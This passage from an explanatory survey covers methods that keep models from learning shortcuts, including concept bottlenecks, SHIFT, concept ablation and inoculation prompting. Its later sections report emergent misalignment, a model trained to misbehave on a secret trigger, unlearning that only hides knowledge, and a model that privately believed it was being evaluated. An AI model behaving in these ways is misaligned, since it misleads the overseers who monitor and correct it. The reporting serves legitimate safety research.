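Each *f* can be any curve, and an expert can look at its graph and redraw it. The transparent model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia patients was of this type, with extra terms for some pairs of columns. Its AUC was 0.86, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.85, so the readable model was no less accurate there.

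A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can set its contribution to zero after the model is fitted. Deleting the asthma column before fitting would be worse, because other features can pick up part of its effect. Suppose asthma lowers the predicted risk of death by 5 percentage points in a linear model, and 60% of patients with an inhaler have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. If inhalers have no other connection with the outcome, a model fitted without the asthma column will give the inhaler a weight of −5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −2.5 points, which is half of the unwanted effect. Keeping the asthma column during fitting assigns the whole effect to asthma, where the doctor can remove it.

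Setting asthma's contribution to zero only gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma. If their risk without special care is much higher, the doctor has to supply the right contribution, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without that care.

A monotonic model enforces a weaker expectation, that the prediction must never fall as some feature rises. If the death rates in four equally large age groups are 4%, 7%, 6% and 12%, the closest rising curve is 4%, 6.5%, 6.5% and 12%. This smooths out a dip that is probably noise. The result is less useful when the data consistently contradict the expectation. Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients and 11% of the others die, and that a tenth of all patients have asthma. A model constrained not to treat asthma as protective fits the data best by predicting 10.5% for everybody,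 which still doesn't reflect the danger of asthma.

### Concept bottlenecks

A radiologist could not interpret a curve for a single pixel, so *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) splits an image classifier in two. One part, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores for concepts that experts have named, such as bone spurs in a knee. The other part, *f*, uses only those scores to predict how severe the arthritis is, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Experts express their expectations about what should matter by choosing the concepts, and a doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and get a new prediction.

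The developer can train *f* on the true concepts or on the scores that a trained *g* produces. They can also train *f* and *g* jointly, minimising the prediction loss plus λ times the loss on the concepts.

On knee X-rays, all three versions of the bottleneck model predicted about as accurately as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they were wrong 20–24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then gave each species one kind of background in training and another in the test. The ordinary network's error rate rose to 63%, while the bottleneck models were wrong about half of the time. The bottleneck helped because the list of concepts contained no backgrounds, but its error rate still more than doubled. The part that recognises concepts is an ordinary network and can learn shortcuts of its own.

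*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. A score labelled "wing colour" may therefore predict wing colour well without using the part of the input that shows the wing.

Unintended information can also get through the bottleneck itself, which researchers call leakage. This differs from the leakage of answers into a data set. In the formal set-up of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), experts annotate concepts with zeros and ones, but *f* receives predicted activations, which can take values in between. Suppose *g* scores a camel's hump at 0.93 on grass and 0.97 on sand. Both scores correctly indicate a hump, so the accuracy on concepts is perfect, yet *f* can infer the ground from the difference. Joint training encourages this whenever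 the listed concepts leave out something that helps to predict the label. Training *f* on true concepts avoids it, because *f* then never learns to use the values in between.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy. Ordinary training requires the concept to be predictable from its part of the network's representation, but that part can also contain other information. The proposed "minimal" version also predicts that part from the concept. In the camel example, knowing that there is a hump isn't enough to tell 0.93 from 0.97, so training would push the two values together.

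Even a bottleneck without leakage needs experts to choose and label its concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that the chosen concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other data sets for the same task.

### Professors and nurses

An expert may find it easier to judge the features a network already uses than to list the right ones in advance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called SHIFT and tests it on the task of telling professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group training would not have helped, because there were no male nurses or female professors to give extra weight to.

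The classifier was a simple linear one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations **x** as a sum of a few parts:

**x** = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) **v**<sub>i</sub> + **b** + error.

Each **v**<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the space of activations, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) is how strongly that direction is present. Most of the *f*<sub>i</sub> are zero for any one input, which tends to make the directions easier to interpret. Here, a "feature" is one of these directions.

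SHIFT then has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were set to zero. Testing thousands of them one at a time would be slow, so the program approximates the changes from slopes. It found 67 features with a substantial effect.
2. **Judge them.** A person looks at the passages of ordinary text that activate each feature most, and at the words that become more or less likely when it is removed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task. One of them, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
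3. **Delete the rejected features** by setting them to zero.
4. **Retrain**, if desired, on the same biographies with the deletions in place.

The researchers tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
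|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting the features and retraining the model worked nearly as well as training on balanced data would have, and retraining on the misleading biographies didn't restore the reliance on gender. Choosing the features by judgement also worked better than choosing them with the balanced data. When the researchers used that data to find and delete the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy on professions was the same, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

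No one could have told from the biographies alone which features stood for gender and which for nursing. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to male doctors. If all the doctors in the data are male, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. SHIFT gets around this by showing a reader passages from a large collection of general text, where a person's profession doesn't determine their gender. The method needs no additional labels, but it needs other text and a reader who understands that text.

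The researchers chose gender as the unwanted signal themselves, so they probably knew what to look for. An expert faced with an unknown shortcut may do worse. The sparse autoencoders also left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part. What a feature responds to can depend on the text used to find it. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature, found in chat conversations, that didn't work as expected on text from the web.

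Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used single neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. That obstacle may be smaller than it seemed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select neurons both by the text that activates them and by what they add to the model's output. Without extra training, these neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead, so a model that has stopped showing an unwanted behaviour may still contain what it needs to resume it.

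### Blocking a direction during training

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to remove them earlier, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer finds directions in a language model's activations that stand for unwanted concepts, for instance by comparing the model before and after a trial round of fine-tuning and reading the texts that activate the directions that changed. The real fine-tuning then runs with those directions blocked. If **v** is a direction of length 1, each activation **h** becomes

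**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**.

For example, if **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (2, 1), then **h** · **v** = 2 and **h**′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along **v**. Fine-tuning can't lower the loss by using a concept whose component is always zero, so it has to fit the examples another way.

The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the chosen directions reduced these answers about tenfold, with no change to the training data and no loss of performance on the narrow task.

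The method fails if the network represents an unwanted concept, such as gender, along two directions and the developer blocks only one, because training can then use the other. The developer also has to recognise the unwanted concept from the trial run alone, before the final training run.

### Naming the unwanted trait

Researchers who describe the unwanted trait in words don't need to find directions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then omit the instruction when they use the model.

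In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish too. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model tended to answer in Spanish without capitals.

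They also trained the model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples had the instruction, the model never answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. As in the XOR task, examples that a model already predicts well have little effect on it. Suppose GPT-4.1 would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The probability left for other answers drops from 0.99 to 0.05, and the pressure to answer in Spanish more often falls to about a twentieth of what it was. The capitals remain as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

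They tested this explanation by teaching a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. The wording of an instruction therefore matters only through the behavior the model has learned to associate with it.

The same approach works on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced malicious answers after fine-tuning on three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow task. One of these data sets contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

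The instruction has to describe the right trait. For insecure code, a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors failed. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared in the user's message. Instructions that mentioned "an unusual token" protected against this, even without naming the marker. Instructions that called the assistant evil without mentioning a marker were much less effective.

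Prompts can also still bring out the trait after inoculation. An inoculated model that had learned to write insecure code behaved normally by default, but the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broader misalignment, even though that instruction had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for malice. Tan and colleagues could not explain this effect, and a developer who tests only the default instruction would miss it.

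### Expectations from a language model

Some researchers get the expectations from a language model, because experts' time is expensive and language models have been trained on much of what experts write. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar reported in 2024 that GPT-4, given only the column names and a description of the task, could pick the most predictive columns about as well as standard statistical tools that use the data. Capstick and colleagues used language models to write prior distributions for linear models, which specify how large each weight probably is and how certain that estimate is. When labelled data were scarce, these priors led to much smaller errors than uninformative ones. In a study that used home sensors to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, the researchers estimate that the priors saved more than six months of labelling.

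These results show that the priors help prediction, but not that they agree with experts. An expert could still reject a column that predicts well, such as the drug that a patient takes for the disease. A direct test would compare the priors with those that experts give for the same columns. Agreement would probably be partial, since the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed many of the requirements that a prompt left out.

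A correct prior may also have little effect. Suppose a language model expects asthma to raise the log-odds of death by 1.0, give or take 0.5, as a textbook might suggest. The hospital records indicate −0.66, with a standard error of 0.1. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty:

(4 × 1.0 + 100 × (−0.66)) / (4 + 100) = −0.60.

The model still treats asthma as protective. With one twenty-fifth as many patients, the standard error would be 0.5 and the estimate would be +0.17. Priors are therefore most useful when data are scarce, and give little protection against a large data set that is misleading throughout. In that case, the expert needs to impose a firm constraint or edit the model.

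### When an explanation looks right

Editing and deleting both start from an explanation of what the model does, and the explanation can be wrong. Even a correct one won't reveal a model's mistake to someone who doesn't know the task, because most explanations, as Chen and colleagues note, come from the model alone.

The explanations also have to be short enough to read. A heatmap explains one decision at a time, and nobody will look at thousands of them. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person can label each cluster as a sensible strategy or a shortcut. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples lacked the shortcut.

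Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, summarise explanations in words instead. Their program silences short segments of a recording to find which ones affect a classifier's answer. It keeps the most important tenth, and six audio-language models describe the audio that remains. Another language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings of the same class, and the program keeps a concept if descriptions from at least three of the six models support it.

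The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They compared each classifier's recall with and without the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected.

| Target | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Telltale concept |
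|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Only "continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

The researchers counted a significant drop in recall as evidence of a shortcut. By that criterion, the classifiers had learned four shortcuts, and the program clearly identified three of them. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which didn't rely on the clock. The size of the drops is less certain because recall with and without the extra sound was measured on different recordings. A classifier trained on birds without wind also did 8 points better on the windy recordings, so those were probably easier.

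Some of the descriptions were wrong. The describers mistook dense applause for an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched noises for sneezing. When the program cut music off abruptly, they heard a beep. A named concept is therefore a good reason to test a classifier, for instance on recordings without laughter, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the concept.

Words can also describe a language model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text, with a higher reward for better reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the text indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so in its answers.

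The text is a bottleneck, and it could leak in the same way as a list of concepts. The two copies could converge on wording that is good for rebuilding activations but misleads human readers, and training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. They checked their audit findings with independent methods.

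The research groups that know these tools best have become less ambitious about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a shift from fully reverse-engineering networks to methods that solve specific problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now mostly works on safety problems that can yield results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

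One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to help monitor deployed models, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
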